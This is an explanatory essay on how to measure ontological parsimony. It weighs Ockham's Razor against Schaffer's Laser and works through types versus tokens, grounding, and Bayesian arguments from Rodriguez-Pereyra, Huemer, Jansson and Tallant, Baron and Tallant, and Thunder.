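# Counting Fundamental Entities or All Entities: How to Measure the Simplicity of Rival Hypotheses

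## What it means for one theory to posit fewer things than another

Occam's razor, the principle that one should not multiply entities beyond necessity, is the best-known form of a preference for simple theories that runs from Aristotle through Newton to present-day physics. It is named after William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century philosopher and theologian, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William of Ockham*, the famous wording appears nowhere in his texts. Philosophers mostly use the razor in disputes about what exists. A materialist, who thinks that everything is physical, may use it against a dualist, who adds minds as a second sort of thing. A nominalist, who does without abstract objects, may use it against a platonist, who accepts numbers and sets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* entry, such appeals are meant more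 to shift the burden of proof onto defenders of the richer theory than to refute the theory.

To apply Occam's razor, one has to know which of two theories posits less, and philosophers disagree about how to determine this. The traditional method counts everything that would have to exist if the theory were true. Since about 2010, several metaphysicians, including Ross Cameron, Jonathan Schaffer and Theodore Sider, have argued for counting only the fundamental things, those from which the rest derive. Others would count a theory's independent assumptions or measure the length of its description, rather than count entities. These methods can rank the same two theories in opposite orders.

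### Commitments and costs

To count what a theory posits, one first needs a way to identify it. The standard notion is that of a theory's ontological commitments, the entities or kinds of entity that must exist if the theory is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Commitment* entry, the usual test comes from the American philosopher W. V. Quine. One restates the theory in formal logic, using the phrase "there is an x such that", and asks what x must range over for the sentences to be true. A theory containing "there is an x such that x is an electron" is committed to electrons, but not to any particular electron, since any one would make the sentence true. False theories have commitments too. A theory of centaurs is committed to centaurs, but a person takes on that commitment only by accepting the theory.

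Some commitments are implicit. "There are parents" mentions no children but cannot be true without them. Other commitments are only apparent. Ockham thought that "Socrates is similar to Plato" does not require a similarity to exist in addition to the two men, because it is enough that Socrates is white and Plato is white.

It is harder to say how far a theory's implicit commitments reach. If a theory is committed to whatever must exist if it is true, then "water exists" carries a commitment to hydrogen, which nobody could have worked out from the sentence alone. And if numbers exist necessarily, even a theory that denies their existence is committed to them. Stricter accounts count only what an ideally rational person could infer from the theory without further evidence. Disputes about what exists therefore tend to recur as disputes about what a theory entails, and no neutral test settles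 all of them.

A theory's commitments are not all costs, meaning features that count against accepting it. Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra, in *The Razor and the Laser* (2018), take this distinction to be the real insight behind the newer way of counting. One can agree that a theory is committed to a million tables and still deny that the tables make it any worse. Metaphysicians call entities that add no cost an ontological free lunch. Quine measured a theory's ontological cost by its commitments, and for a long time few people saw a reason to distinguish the two.

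### Few things and few principles

A theory can also be called simple because it can be stated briefly, whatever it posits. The literature usually calls economy in things parsimony and economy in principles elegance. Older authors do not always distinguish the two. Aristotle preferred the demonstration with fewer postulates, and Einstein wanted the smallest number of hypotheses or axioms, so both were recommending elegance. Lavoisier was recommending parsimony when he argued that chemistry could manage without phlogiston, the substance earlier chemists posited to explain burning.

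A theory that posits fewer things often needs more complicated laws. Astronomers who posited Neptune before anyone had seen it added a planet and kept the laws of celestial mechanics as they were. Without the planet, they would have had to complicate the laws to account for the disturbed orbits of the other planets. A theory can also become more elegant without positing fewer things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Simplicity* points out that the steps from Ptolemy to Copernicus and from Copernicus to Kepler reduced the number of epicycles (circles riding on circles) and adjustable quantities in the model. Neither step removed any object from the sky. The two kinds of simplicity reliably agree only when a posited thing explains nothing, because deleting it both shortens the theory and reduces the number of things it posits.

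A theory can also be economical in its primitive concepts, which are the ones it uses without defining them. Philosophers call this ideological parsimony, after Quine's use of "ideology" for the ideas a theory can express. It differs from positing few objects, because a theory can have few primitive concepts and a vast number of objects, as set theory does.

### Other things being equal

Ockham's razor is usually stated as an order not to multiply entities. As a rule for choosing between theories, it makes the weaker claim that, other things being equal, it is rational to prefer the theory that posits less. This leaves open how much weight parsimony has relative to accuracy, scope or elegance, and it may have very little. Baron and Tallant's *Do not revise Ockham's razor without necessity* (2018) accordingly treats the razor as a comparative principle that ranks theories in one respect. An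 overall verdict would also require a score for every other virtue. The biologist Kent Holsinger complained that rival hypotheses seldom explain the facts equally well, so the razor is of little use in practice. His complaint is fair if the razor is only a tie-breaker, but parsimony can still be one consideration among several when there is no tie.

Preferring a theory can also mean either believing it or only adopting it for working purposes, and reasons for believing it need not be reasons for adopting it. The philosopher of science Elliott Sober further distinguishes an agnostic razor, by which we leave unicorns out of our theory, from an atheistic one, by which we deny that there are any. The agnostic razor is easy to defend, because physics plus unicorns entails physics alone and so cannot be more probable. No such argument supports the atheistic razor, because physics plus unicorns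 does not entail physics without unicorns.

Authors use the razor's phrases "without necessity" and "beyond necessity" interchangeably. On the usual reading, an entity is necessary if it is needed to explain the phenomena. If a householder finds three sets of footprints of different sizes, the razor gives no reason to prefer a single burglar, because the second and third help explain the footprints. Only entities that don't contribute to an explanation count against a theory. Baron and Tallant observe that this reading threatens to turn parsimony into a principle about explanatory power, though they think the debate over what to count would go the same way if restated in those terms. Ockham himself accepted a wider range of grounds for positing an entity. In his fullest statement, he allowed self-evident reasoning, experience and the authority of Scripture.

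Theories can sometimes be compared without counting. If the second theory posits everything the first does and something more, the first is more parsimonious. This comparison is enough when the second theory only adds an idle entity. More often, each theory posits something the other lacks, and comparing them requires deciding what to count.

### Types and tokens

A type is a kind of thing, such as the electron, and a token is a single instance, such as this electron. Suppose something has damaged a lawn. One hypothesis is that twelve rabbits did it, and another is that a deer and three rabbits did. The first posits twelve animals of one kind, and the second posits four animals of two kinds. The first is more qualitatively parsimonious, meaning that it posits fewer types, and the second is more quantitatively parsimonious, meaning that it posits fewer tokens.

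Most philosophers who appeal to the razor have types in mind. In his 1973 book *Counterfactuals*, David Lewis wrote that economy in types was good in a philosophical or empirical hypothesis, but "I recognise no presumption whatever in ...". The distinction helped him defend his belief that other possible worlds exist just as ours does. This belief posits an enormous number of things, but he could answer that they were all of a kind that everyone already accepted.

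In *Quantitative Parsimony*, Nolan (1997) argued against Lewis that we should minimise the number of entities within each kind as well as the number of kinds. He drew his evidence from cases in the history of science where the only relevant difference between rival theories seemed to be how many new things they posited. Suppose that one unseen particle would explain an observation, that seventeen million particles making smaller contributions would explain it too, and that the hypotheses don't differ in any other way. If the number of entities within a kind doesn't matter, as Lewis held, we should suspend judgement between them. Nolan finds this incredible, and it is hard to disagree.

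Nolan's thesis is modest, however. He does not hold that economy in tokens is among the most important virtues, or that it ever outweighs another, and he leaves open whether it rests on something deeper. A defender of Lewis might say that the real problem with the seventeen million is some loss of explanatory power. Nolan could accept this, since it would explain why the number matters without showing that it is irrelevant.

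Counting types is difficult because someone has to decide where one type ends and the next begins. It is unclear, for example, whether a particle made of familiar constituents in an unfamiliar arrangement is a new kind, or whether a new species counts as one, since it presumably contains no new basic ingredient. Most people would demand far more evidence for a new kind of matter than for a new subspecies of spider, but each adds one to a bare count of types.

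### Fundamental and derived entities

A wooden table and the particles in it both exist, but they do not seem to be separate additions to the room. The table exists because the particles exist and are arranged as they are. A carpenter caused the table to exist, whereas the particles sustain it now by making it up. Metaphysicians call this second relation grounding, and Saenz, in *Ontology* (2020), describes it as non-causal, constitutive dependence. On a common view, a set exists in virtue of its members in the same way, and so does the sum of any two objects, however unrelated. Saenz's example, borrowed from Lynne Rudder Baker, is the sum of your left eyebrow and Tony Blair's favourite shirt.

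A fundamental entity does not exist in virtue of anything else, while a derived entity (often called "derivative" or "non-fundamental") exists in virtue of more fundamental ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the fundamental entities are independent and together form a complete basis on which everything else depends. A theory needs a bridging principle to get from this basis to everything else. A bridging principle is a claim that things of one sort, suitably arranged, make things of another sort exist. One example is the claim that particles arranged in the shape of a table compose a table, which someone who believes in particles may reject.

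Derived entities are real, not illusions or figures of speech. A theory that posits both particles and tables is committed to both, so it is false if there are no tables. It is still open whether the tables make the theory less simple.

"Fundamental" here does not mean what physicists mean by "elementary". Schaffer holds that the universe as a whole is the one fundamental concrete thing and that its parts, down to the smallest particle, exist in virtue of it, a view called priority monism. He can hold this view and still accept every finding of particle physics, including which particles are elementary.

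### The Razor and the Laser

With these terms in place, the two leading principles are short. Schaffer named the second of them in 2015.

- **The Razor:** do not multiply entities without necessity.
- **The Laser:** do not multiply fundamental entities without necessity.

As worded, the Laser adds nothing to the Razor, because anyone who avoids multiplying entities of every sort already avoids multiplying fundamental ones. Baron and Tallant noticed that the Razor therefore implies the Laser, and they supplied the missing half of Schaffer's view, a thesis they call Free Derivatives. It holds that a difference in the number of derived entities never makes one theory preferable to another on grounds of parsimony. The Laser, properly understood, combines this thesis with the command not to multiply fundamental entities. Only the thesis is contentious, since supporters of the Razor already accept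 the command.

Saenz states the two principles as measures of simplicity, which makes their opposition clearer. Under the Razor, one theory is simpler than another exactly when it has fewer entities; under the Laser, exactly when it has fewer ungrounded entities. Neither measure implies the other, and the two can conflict. A theory is committed to its derived entities on either principle, but they count against it only under the Razor.

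The second measure also requires more information than the first. Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra imagine two theories that posit the same particular objects and the same properties, with more objects than properties. In the first theory the objects are fundamental and ground the properties, while in the second the reverse is true. The Razor favours neither theory, because both posit the same entities. The Laser favours the second, because it posits fewer fundamental entities.

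Both principles can apply to types or to tokens, which makes four measures. Schaffer did not separate the two versions of the Laser, and Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra follow him because their arguments hold for both. These four are the standard options, though Saenz has since proposed another, based on grounding, in *Measuring Ontological Simplicity* (2024).

### One example under four measures

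Suppose two theories of a very small world explain the observations equally well. Theory A posits three simple particles, meaning particles without parts, and every whole they compose. Three particles form three pairs and one trio, so A has seven objects, three fundamental and four derived. Theory B posits four simple particles that never compose anything, so it has four objects, all fundamental. Simple particles count as one type of object and composite wholes as another.

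| What one counts | Theory A | Theory B | More parsimonious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 7 | 4 | B |
| All types | 2 | 1 | B |
| Fundamental tokens | 3 | 4 | A |
| Fundamental types | 1 | 1 | Neither |

The theories are the same in every row, so which one counts as simpler depends on the measure. Comparing the lists of objects without counting would not help, because B has a fourth particle that A lacks and A has wholes that B lacks. Someone who agrees with Lewis about types will prefer B if derived types count and will have no preference if they do not. Someone who agrees with Nolan that tokens matter, and with Schaffer that derived ones do not count against a theory, will prefer A.

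The entries in the table depend on earlier decisions. If pairs and trios are different kinds of whole, A has three types. If Schaffer is right that wholes ground their parts, the trio is the only fundamental object in A and the other six derive from it, which widens A's advantage in fundamental tokens to one against four.

The gap between the measures widens quickly with the number of particles. If every combination of particles forms a whole, *n* particles yield 2ⁿ − 1 objects, counting the particles themselves. A theory with ten particles and all their wholes therefore posits 1,023 objects, while a rival with eleven particles and no wholes posits eleven. The Razor applied to tokens favours the rival by 1,012 objects, but the Laser applied to tokens favours the first theory by one particle.

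## The case for counting every entity

Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra, who support the Razor, value economy in entities because it makes a theory more likely to be ontologically adequate, meaning that it posits all the real entities and no others. If two theories explain the facts equally well, one that posits 100 particles is more likely to be adequate than one that posits 101. Every entity a theory posits, whether fundamental or derived, adds a chance of error because it might not exist.

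Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra acknowledge that this aim does not settle what to count. Supporters of the Razor assume that theories with fewer entities are more likely to posit only real ones, and supporters of the Laser can assume the same of theories with fewer fundamental entities. Each side needs a reason for its assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers sometimes treat the preference for simplicity as self-evident. Several defenders of counting every entity have instead tried to derive this preference from probability theory.

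### Longer lists of existence claims

Rodriguez-Pereyra gave the shortest of these arguments in his 2002 book *Resemblance Nominalism*. He treats a theory's commitments as a conjunction of claims, each asserting that one entity exists. If the claims are independent, so that the truth of one does not affect the probability of another, the probability of the conjunction is the product of their probabilities. If each claim has a probability of 0.9, a theory with three entities has a probability of 0.9³ = 0.729, and a theory with five has a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The calculation is the same whether or not the entities are fundamental.

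The argument requires the claims to be equally probable as well as independent. If their probabilities differ, the number of entities is a poor guide to risk. A single entity with a probability of 0.5 is riskier to posit than three independent entities with a probability of 0.9 each. The independence requirement is harder to meet. The existence of one electron makes a second more probable, so the second adds less risk than the first. A derived entity depends even more closely on whatever grounds it. If particles arranged in a certain way make a table exist, the table must exist whenever particles are arranged that way.

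Rodriguez-Pereyra later showed, with Fiddaman, that the argument can favour the Laser. In their example, one theory posits a single fundamental entity that grounds four derived ones, and its rival posits two fundamental entities that ground one derived entity each. If each fundamental entity has a probability of 0.9 and the derived entities add no risk, the first theory has a probability of 0.9 and its rival has 0.81, even though the first theory posits five entities in all and the rival only four.

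Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra reach this result by supposing that the evidence does not confirm the grounding claims in either theory, and inferring that the derived entities do not affect the probabilities. The inference is doubtful, because adding even an unconfirmed claim to a theory makes the theory less probable unless the theory already guarantees it. If the grounding claims are independent and each has a probability of 0.9, the theory with five entities falls to about 0.59 and its rival to about 0.66, so the theory with fewer entities in total is more probable. If one bridging principle with a probability of 0.9 covers all the derived entities in both theories, the figures are 0.81 and 0.73, so the theory with fewer fundamental entities is more probable. The conjunction argument therefore supports counting a theory's independent claims, and that number equals the number of entities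 only if each entity needs a claim of its own.

The argument also compares a theory that affirms five entities with one that affirms three and is silent about the other two, so it supports only the agnostic razor. The figures above count strongly against the atheistic razor, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ockham's Razor* calls a razor of denial. A theory that affirms all five entities has a probability of about 0.59, while one that affirms three and denies two has a probability of 0.729 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.007. Denying an entity is more probable than affirming it only when the entity is less likely than not to exist. If each entity has a probability of 0.1, the theory that affirms all five has a probability of 0.00001, and the theory that affirms three and denies two has a probability of about 0.0008.

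This matters for the aim that Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra assign to economy, because a theory that leaves out something real is not ontologically adequate either. A defender of the total count can answer that an entity nobody needs for any explanation usually has a starting probability well below one half. That is plausible for unicorns but much less obvious for a table when the theory already includes the particles, and the two sides disagree about the table's starting probability.

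Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, gives two other reasons for assigning smaller theories a higher initial probability. The first is that the number of entities a theory can posit has a minimum of zero but no maximum. Since the probabilities of all the possible totals must add up to one, they have to approach zero as the total grows, for example by halving at each step. They could still rise before they fall, so this does not show that one entity is always more likely than two. The second reason is that there are more large theories than small ones, because each new entity allows further hypotheses about its nature. If the truth is equally likely to lie among two small theories or among ten large ones, each small theory has an average probability of 0.25 and each large one 0.05. Both reasons leave open which entities to count, so supporters of the Laser could apply them to fundamental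 entities alone.

### Narrower predictions

Huemer thinks a different argument, the likelihood account, is the most promising. A theory's likelihood is the probability that the evidence would have if the theory were true. By Bayes' theorem, evidence E changes the relative probability of a simple theory S and a complex theory C as follows:

P(S|E) / P(C|E) = [P(S) / P(C)] × [P(E|S) / P(E|C)]

If the two theories start out equally probable, the one with the higher likelihood ends up more probable. Huemer argues that the simpler theory usually has the higher likelihood, because it is compatible with fewer possible observations and so gives each of them a higher probability.

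Baron and Tallant illustrate the argument with dice. Someone rolls a die out of sight and reports a three. Before the roll, the die was equally likely to have four sides or six. A four-sided die gives a three with a probability of 1/4 and a six-sided die with a probability of 1/6, so the report raises the probability that the die has four sides from 0.5 to 0.6. A three supports that hypothesis only because other reports, such as a five, would have ruled it out.

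In scientific theories, the extra freedom comes from adjustable parameters, quantities that a theory leaves open. A straight line has two and a parabola has three. A parabola can pass as close as one likes to any three points, but very few sets of three points lie on a line. Points that do lie close to a line therefore support the linear hypothesis more strongly. According to Huemer, additional entities add freedom in the same way. A hypothesis with one unseen planet has one mass and one orbit to adjust, while a hypothesis with 83 unseen planets has 83 of each and could fit far more possible observations.

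Karl Popper objected to an earlier proposal of this kind, arguing that simpler theories are often less probable than complex ones. For example, if a line counts as a parabola with no curvature, the parabolic hypothesis is true whenever the linear one is, so it cannot be less probable. Huemer avoids the problem by stipulating that the parabola must curve, so the two hypotheses cannot both be true. He also considers theories that fix all their parameters in advance. A particular line and a particular parabola may both fit the data almost perfectly, so their likelihoods hardly differ. But the parabola is true only if three numbers are right, instead of two, which makes it less probable before considering the data.

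Baron and Tallant use the likelihood account against the Laser. In their example, Theory P posits one fundamental entity, *a*, and three derived ones, *c*, *d* and *e*. Theory Q posits two fundamental entities, *a* and *b*, and one derived one, *c*. An experiment then reveals one derived entity at random, and it is *c*. The probability of this result is 1/3 under P and 1 under Q. If the theories were equally probable beforehand, Q now has a probability of 0.75. The Razor also favours Q, because Q has three entities in total and P has four, whereas the Laser favours P because it has fewer fundamental entities.

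These figures depend on the design of the experiment. Other experiments on the same two theories give different results:

| Experiment | Result | Likelihood under P | Likelihood under Q | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals one derived entity at random | *c* | 1/3 | 1 | Q |
| Reveals one derived entity at random | *d* | 1/3 | 0 | P |
| Reveals one fundamental entity at random | *a* | 1 | 1/2 | P |
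| Reveals one entity of either sort at random | *c* | 1/4 | 1/3 | Q |
| Checks whether *c* exists | It does | 1 | 1 | Neither |

An experiment that draws only from derived entities, or only from fundamental ones, counts against a theory that has many entities of that kind. The total count is the right measure when the experiment draws from all entities alike and finds one that both theories posit. Real observations seldom work like that. Someone who looks for a particular thing and finds it is in the situation described in the last row, where the numbers of other entities make no difference.

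Baron and Tallant consider the worry that *a* must be different in P and Q if it grounds three things in P and only one in Q. The theories would then differ in more than how much they posit. They respond with a version in which P and Q have no entities in common. This removes the worry, but Q no longer contains *c*, so an experiment that revealed *c* would count against Q. The example works only if both theories contain the derived entity that the experiment reveals.

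Someone might also object that derived entities are not adjustable, because the fundamental ones fix them. Baron and Tallant reply that the Eiffel Tower's particles could exist without the Tower, and that the Tower could have been made of other particles. Both claims are true, but if the particles existed without the Tower, they would be arranged differently. Once a theory specifies the arrangement and a bridging principle, nothing about the Tower is left to adjust.

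Their other reply is better. Even if only the fundamental entities are adjustable, two theories that disagree about derived entities can allow different ranges of observations and therefore have different likelihoods. Whatever is fundamental, the world could have contained one more apple, and we would have found out by seeing it. Derived entities can therefore affect which theory the evidence supports. But the likelihood account does not show that every derived entity counts against a theory, because an extra entity that leaves the range of possible observations unchanged does not change the likelihood.

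Huemer makes the same point about counting in general with one of his own examples. A computer and a lamp go off at the same moment. A power failure would explain this, and so would a burnt-out bulb together with a computer crash. The power failure is much better supported, because it would have stopped both devices at once, whereas the bulb and the computer could have failed at any two times. Now suppose the owner comes home after six months away and finds both devices off. The power-failure hypothesis still posits one cause and its rival two, but the evidence now favours two, because bulbs and computers often fail within six months and the power is seldom off at the moment somebody comes home. In Huemer's view, the simplicity of the power-failure hypothesis is irrelevant in the second case, not merely outweighed. He also doubts that the likelihood account helps in typical philosophical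 disputes.

### Extra assumptions

A hypothesis that posits more entities may also need an extra assumption to explain what its rival explains without one. Jansson and Tallant (2016) base their defence of economy in tokens on this point in *Quantitative Parsimony: Probably for the Better*. In a simplified version of their main example, half a unit of spin seems to disappear in a radioactive decay, although physicists expect spin to be conserved. One hypothesis is that the decay releases one unseen particle with a spin of ½, and another is that it releases two, each with a spin of ¼. Both account for the missing spin. But if there were quarter-spin particles, we would expect to be able to detect one by itself, and nobody has. The two-particle hypothesis therefore needs an extra assumption, such as that a law makes the particles appear only in pairs, or that nobody has yet done the right experiment.

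Without the pairing law, the evidence is less probable on the two-particle hypothesis than on the one-particle hypothesis. With the law added, both hypotheses entail the evidence, but the two-particle hypothesis becomes a conjunction, which cannot be more probable than either of its parts. Suppose each hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.2, and the pairing law has a probability of 0.3 if there are two particles. The two-particle hypothesis and the law together then have a probability of 0.06, against 0.2 for one particle. If independent evidence raised the law's probability to 0.95, the combination would have a probability of 0.19, and the advantage of the one-particle hypothesis would almost disappear. Jansson and Tallant think the case for one particle should weaken in this way as the pairing law gains support.

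This argument is more secure than Rodriguez-Pereyra's because it does not assume that all existence claims are independent or equally probable. It does assume that, given what we already know, the hypothesis with fewer entities starts out at least as probable as its rival. Jansson and Tallant accept that background knowledge might instead favour two particles. They also compare the economical hypothesis with only one rival at a time. If there were five rivals, each with a probability of 0.06, their combined probability would be 0.3. One particle could then be more likely than any particular larger number but less likely than there being more than one particle.

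Jansson and Tallant defend a principle narrower than Ockham's Razor. It applies to hypotheses that compete directly to explain the same thing, with background knowledge held fixed. Other things being equal, it favours the hypothesis whose explanation involves the fewest entities. They reject a general rule to minimise everything that exists. Suppose scientists agreed that the universe will eventually collapse. The general rule would favour an early collapse, because fewer decays would release fewer particles. Jansson and Tallant think parsimony gives an early collapse no support, whereas a referee for their paper thought it gave some support that other considerations outweigh.

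The general rule also has a problem with infinite totals. For someone who believes in infinitely many numbers, the total is infinite whether a decay releases one particle or seventeen million. Nolan suggested counting the members of each kind separately, so that numbers don't affect the count of particles. But Jansson and Tallant point out that this fails if the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many decays. Comparing explanations of a single decay avoids the problem.

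Their principle conflicts with the Laser in an important way, because it can count derived entities. If the particles released in the decay turned out to be derived, the argument for positing one rather than two would be the same. But the principle does not count everything, since it leaves out entities that play no part in the explanation, such as the sum of an eyebrow and a shirt.

Baron and Tallant nevertheless apply the argument to Theories P and Q. They describe P as making all the existence claims that Q makes and one more, which would make P less probable. P does make one more claim in total, but it does not include *b*, so it does not make all of Q's claims. They also describe no evidence that P could explain only with an extra assumption. To conclude that P is less probable, they have to assume that the claims are independent and equally probable, as Rodriguez-Pereyra did. If each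 claim has a probability of 0.9, P has a probability of about 0.66 and Q about 0.73.

Their more general argument does not depend on the example. Some theories, in psychology for instance, do not mention fundamental entities. If one psychological hypothesis is more probable than another because it posits less, it must posit fewer derived entities. Anyone who defends the Laser on probabilistic grounds therefore has to explain why derived entities make no difference to probability when they seem to make one here. This is a reasonable demand, but a defender could meet it by showing that when derived entities do matter to the evidence, something other than their number is responsible.

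### A simpler principle

Da Vee's *Why Ockham's Razor Should Be Preferred to the Laser* (2020) compares the simplicity of the two principles themselves. The Laser is more complicated because it adds an exception for derived entities to the Razor's general ban. If the two were otherwise equally good, this would be a reason to keep the Razor, and supporters of the Laser would have to justify the exception.

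This argument appeals to elegance rather than parsimony, since neither principle posits any entities. It has some force for anyone who thinks that elegance matters in philosophical principles as well as in scientific theories. But how complicated the Laser looks depends on its wording. Schaffer states it as a single ban, one word longer than the Razor, and the exception becomes a separate clause only when one spells out that derived entities do not count against a theory. The same reasoning would count against Lewis's version of the razor, which makes an exception for tokens, though Nolan did not use it against him. An extra clause is a minor defect in a principle, and it could decide the matter only if the other arguments favored neither the Razor nor the Laser.

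## The case for counting only fundamental entities

Schaffer gave the fullest argument for exempting derived entities in his 2015 paper *What Not to Multiply without Necessity*. He had favoured this way of counting since 2007, and others took it up. Cameron wrote in 2010 that we should assess a theory's parsimony by what it treats as fundamental. In 2013 Sider restricted his simplicity principle to theories about the fundamental nature of the world, although he was mainly interested in economy of primitive concepts. Daniel Korman defended counting only fundamental entities in 2015, and so did Karen Bennett in her 2017 book *Making Things Up*.

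Counting only fundamental entities lets metaphysicians keep things that parsimony seemed to rule out. A nominalist, for example, can accept properties by identifying each one with a set of individuals and holding that sets exist in virtue of their members. The properties are then real but do not make the theory less simple. Schaffer benefits more than most, because his priority monism posits only one fundamental concrete thing, the universe, and no rival can posit fewer. However, Baron and Tallant point out that if monism is true and only fundamental entities count, anything else that anyone posits is derived and therefore does not count, so parsimony is of very little use in choosing between hypotheses.

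Some people say that most metaphysicians hold this view, but there seems to be no survey on the question. Thunder (2021), in *There is no reason to replace the Razor with the Laser*, says it is common to meet philosophers who recommend the change, and names the five above. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, has counted 111 citations of Schaffer's 2015 paper, but his critics cite it too, so the count measures attention rather than agreement. Saenz's *Measuring Ontological Simplicity* treats the total count and the fundamental count as equally standard. The view also still has active opponents. A talk at AAP 2026, the conference of the Australasian Association of Philosophy, defended the view that there may be no free entities at all.

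### Esther and Feng

Schaffer first argues from an imaginary episode in physics. Esther posits 100 types of fundamental particle. Her theory makes excellent predictions, and physicists adopt it. Feng then discovers that all of Esther's particles are made of 10 types of string in various combinations. Feng's theory includes both the particles and the strings, so it posits 110 types, but only 10 of them are fundamental. If every type counts, Feng has made physics less economical, and physicists should prefer Esther's theory, other things being equal. Schaffer thinks this is obviously backwards. He considers the episode a model of scientific progress and explains why by counting only fundamental types, which Feng reduces from 100 to 10.

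Baron and Tallant reply that other things are not equal. Schaffer himself describes Feng's theory as deeper, more unified and more elegant, so someone who counts all entities can accept that the strings count against it but hold that these advantages outweigh them. Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra think the advantage is explanatory, because Feng's theory explains everything that Esther's does and also explains her particles, which her own theory has to take as given. They add that the case could not establish the whole of the Laser. It shows at most that having fewer fundamental entities is better, which supporters of the Razor already believe, and not that the 100 derived types don't count against a theory.

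Baron and Tallant invent a case that supports the opposite conclusion, to show how little such cases prove. Charlie's theory has the same numbers as Feng's. Zibeon then explains the same things with 20 types of particle.

| Theory | Fundamental types | Derived types | All types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esther | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Feng | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Charlie | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Zibeon | 10 | 20 | 30 |

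Zibeon's theory seems better than Charlie's, yet the Laser ranks them equally. Schaffer could answer that we prefer Zibeon's theory because it is more unified. Baron and Tallant agree, since they said the same about Feng's theory. The theories in each pair differ in more than how much they posit, so we can't use either pair to decide what to count.

Schaffer judges that Feng's theory does not offend against economy at all. Thunder thinks this gives Schaffer a good reply to a critic who says that the theory's merits outweigh its lack of economy, since that critic still treats it as uneconomical. Thunder attributes Schaffer's judgement to the way Schaffer tells the story. Feng has a "moment of genius" and "discovers" a deeper theory, so readers assume that the strings exist. If they do, Thunder argues, positing them was necessary, and the Razor forbids only unnecessary posits. Described without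 the admiring language, one theory has 100 fundamental entities and the other has 10 fundamental and 100 derived ones. Thunder expects people to judge that pair by whichever principle they already hold.

Thunder is probably right about the effect of the storytelling, but a posit can be true without being necessary. If a householder guesses that there were three burglars before finding any footprints, at least two of them are posited without necessity, even if the guess is correct. A better reply to Schaffer is that the strings help explain why there are these 100 types of particle, so on the usual reading of "necessity" they do not count against Feng's theory, whether or not they exist. Thunder's stripped-down pair of theories leaves out this explanation, because it no longer specifies that the 10 fundamental entities make up the other theory's 100.

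### The analogy with concepts

Schaffer also compares economy in entities with economy in concepts. In his example, Georg develops a version of set theory with 10 primitive concepts, from which he defines 40 more. Hamsa then finds a version with a single primitive concept, from which she defines 99 others, including all of Georg's. Her theory has 100 concepts and his has 50, but hers is clearly more economical. Schaffer concludes that only primitive concepts count against a theory. Defined concepts relate to primitive ones much as derived entities relate to fundamental ones, so he thinks it is reasonable, without evidence to the contrary, to expect that derived entities don't count either.

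Baron and Tallant reject the claim about concepts. Hamsa's theory is more unified than Georg's, and her additional concepts are useful, so she has not multiplied concepts without necessity. They also compare two theories that each have one primitive. Gail defines 99 useful concepts from hers, while Milena defines 299, of which only 50 are useful. Milena's theory seems worse, and the number of primitives cannot explain why.

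Other critics accept what Schaffer says about concepts but attack his analogy between concepts and entities. Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra point out that simmering is to tomato soup what grilling is to steak, yet grilling changes the colour of steak and simmering doesn't change the colour of the soup. To know whether an analogy holds in some respect, they argue, one has to know why the first case is as it is. In their view, economy in concepts is valuable because it makes a theory easier to understand. An ideally intelligent reader who understands the primitives can understand anything defined from them, so additional definitions do no harm. Economy in entities has no such benefit, because anyone who has the concept of an electron can understand a theory of a thousand electrons as easily as a theory of two.

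Thunder thinks this is the wrong explanation. For the analogy to work, economy in concepts must make a theory more likely to be true, as economy in entities supposedly does. Being easy to understand cannot make a theory more likely to be true, because two formulations of one theory are equally probable even if one is easier to understand.

His own explanation is that defined concepts can be eliminated. Suppose a theory holds that two objects overlap, and defines "overlap" as having a part in common. We can replace "overlap" with its definition. The new version has one fewer concept but the same content, and therefore the same probability. If defined concepts counted against a theory, the new version would be more probable than the old one, which is impossible.

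Thunder concludes that the reason for ignoring defined concepts does not apply to derived entities. If we replace "there is a table" with "there are particles arranged in the shape of a table", the new theory, unlike the old one, is compatible with the view that particles never compose anything. The two theories make different claims about the world, so one may be more probable than the other.

A supporter of the Laser could respond by adding to the theory the bridging principle that particles arranged in the shape of a table compose a table. Deleting the sentence "there is a table" would then leave the theory's content unchanged, because the rest of the theory would entail it. The bridging principle would do for the table what the definition did for "overlap". Unlike a definition that merely introduces a word, a bridging principle can be false, so accepting one carries a risk. But this is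 the risk of accepting one principle, and it is the same for one table as for a million. Thunder has shown that the reason for not counting defined concepts does not extend to derived entities, but it does not follow that each derived entity counts against the theory.

### Bang for the buck

Schaffer's remaining argument is that good theories do a lot with a little. For concepts, this means defining as many as possible, especially useful ones, from as few primitives as possible. He proposes a parallel principle for entities, which he calls Ontological Bang for the Buck. A theory should strike the best balance between having few fundamental entities and having many derived ones, again especially useful ones. This goes further than the Laser by treating derived entities as a benefit, because they show that the fundamental entities can produce something.

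Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra cannot see why producing things should be a merit in itself. A theory's ontology is good if the things it posits are real, and positing more things helps only if those things exist. They also point out that Schaffer's principle has the odd implication that the best theories are those in which every entity grounds at least one other. If two theories are otherwise equally good, it is hard to see why we should prefer the one in which every entity grounds another.

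Schaffer raises the objection that his own principle rewards overproduction. In the classical version of mereology, the theory of parts and wholes, three particles compose four wholes. In what Schaffer calls doubled mereology, every whole has a twin with exactly the same proper parts (parts other than the whole itself), so the same three particles compose eight. The extra wholes hardly seem to make it a better theory.

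His first answer is that nobody has found a use for the twins, and the principle is to posit useful entities in particular. Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra reply that the principle then depends entirely on usefulness. It amounts to advice to posit derived entities when they are useful, which a supporter of the Razor can follow.

Schaffer also appeals to other theoretical virtues. Doubled mereology needs less elegant axioms, and it violates extensionality, the condition that no two wholes have exactly the same proper parts. Classical mereology is the most permissive system that satisfies this condition. This excludes the twins, but Schaffer cannot show that some independent constraint would exclude every other pointless surplus. As a last resort, he is willing to give up the principle and rely on his other two arguments. Derived entities could then count neither for nor against a theory, or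 count slightly against it.
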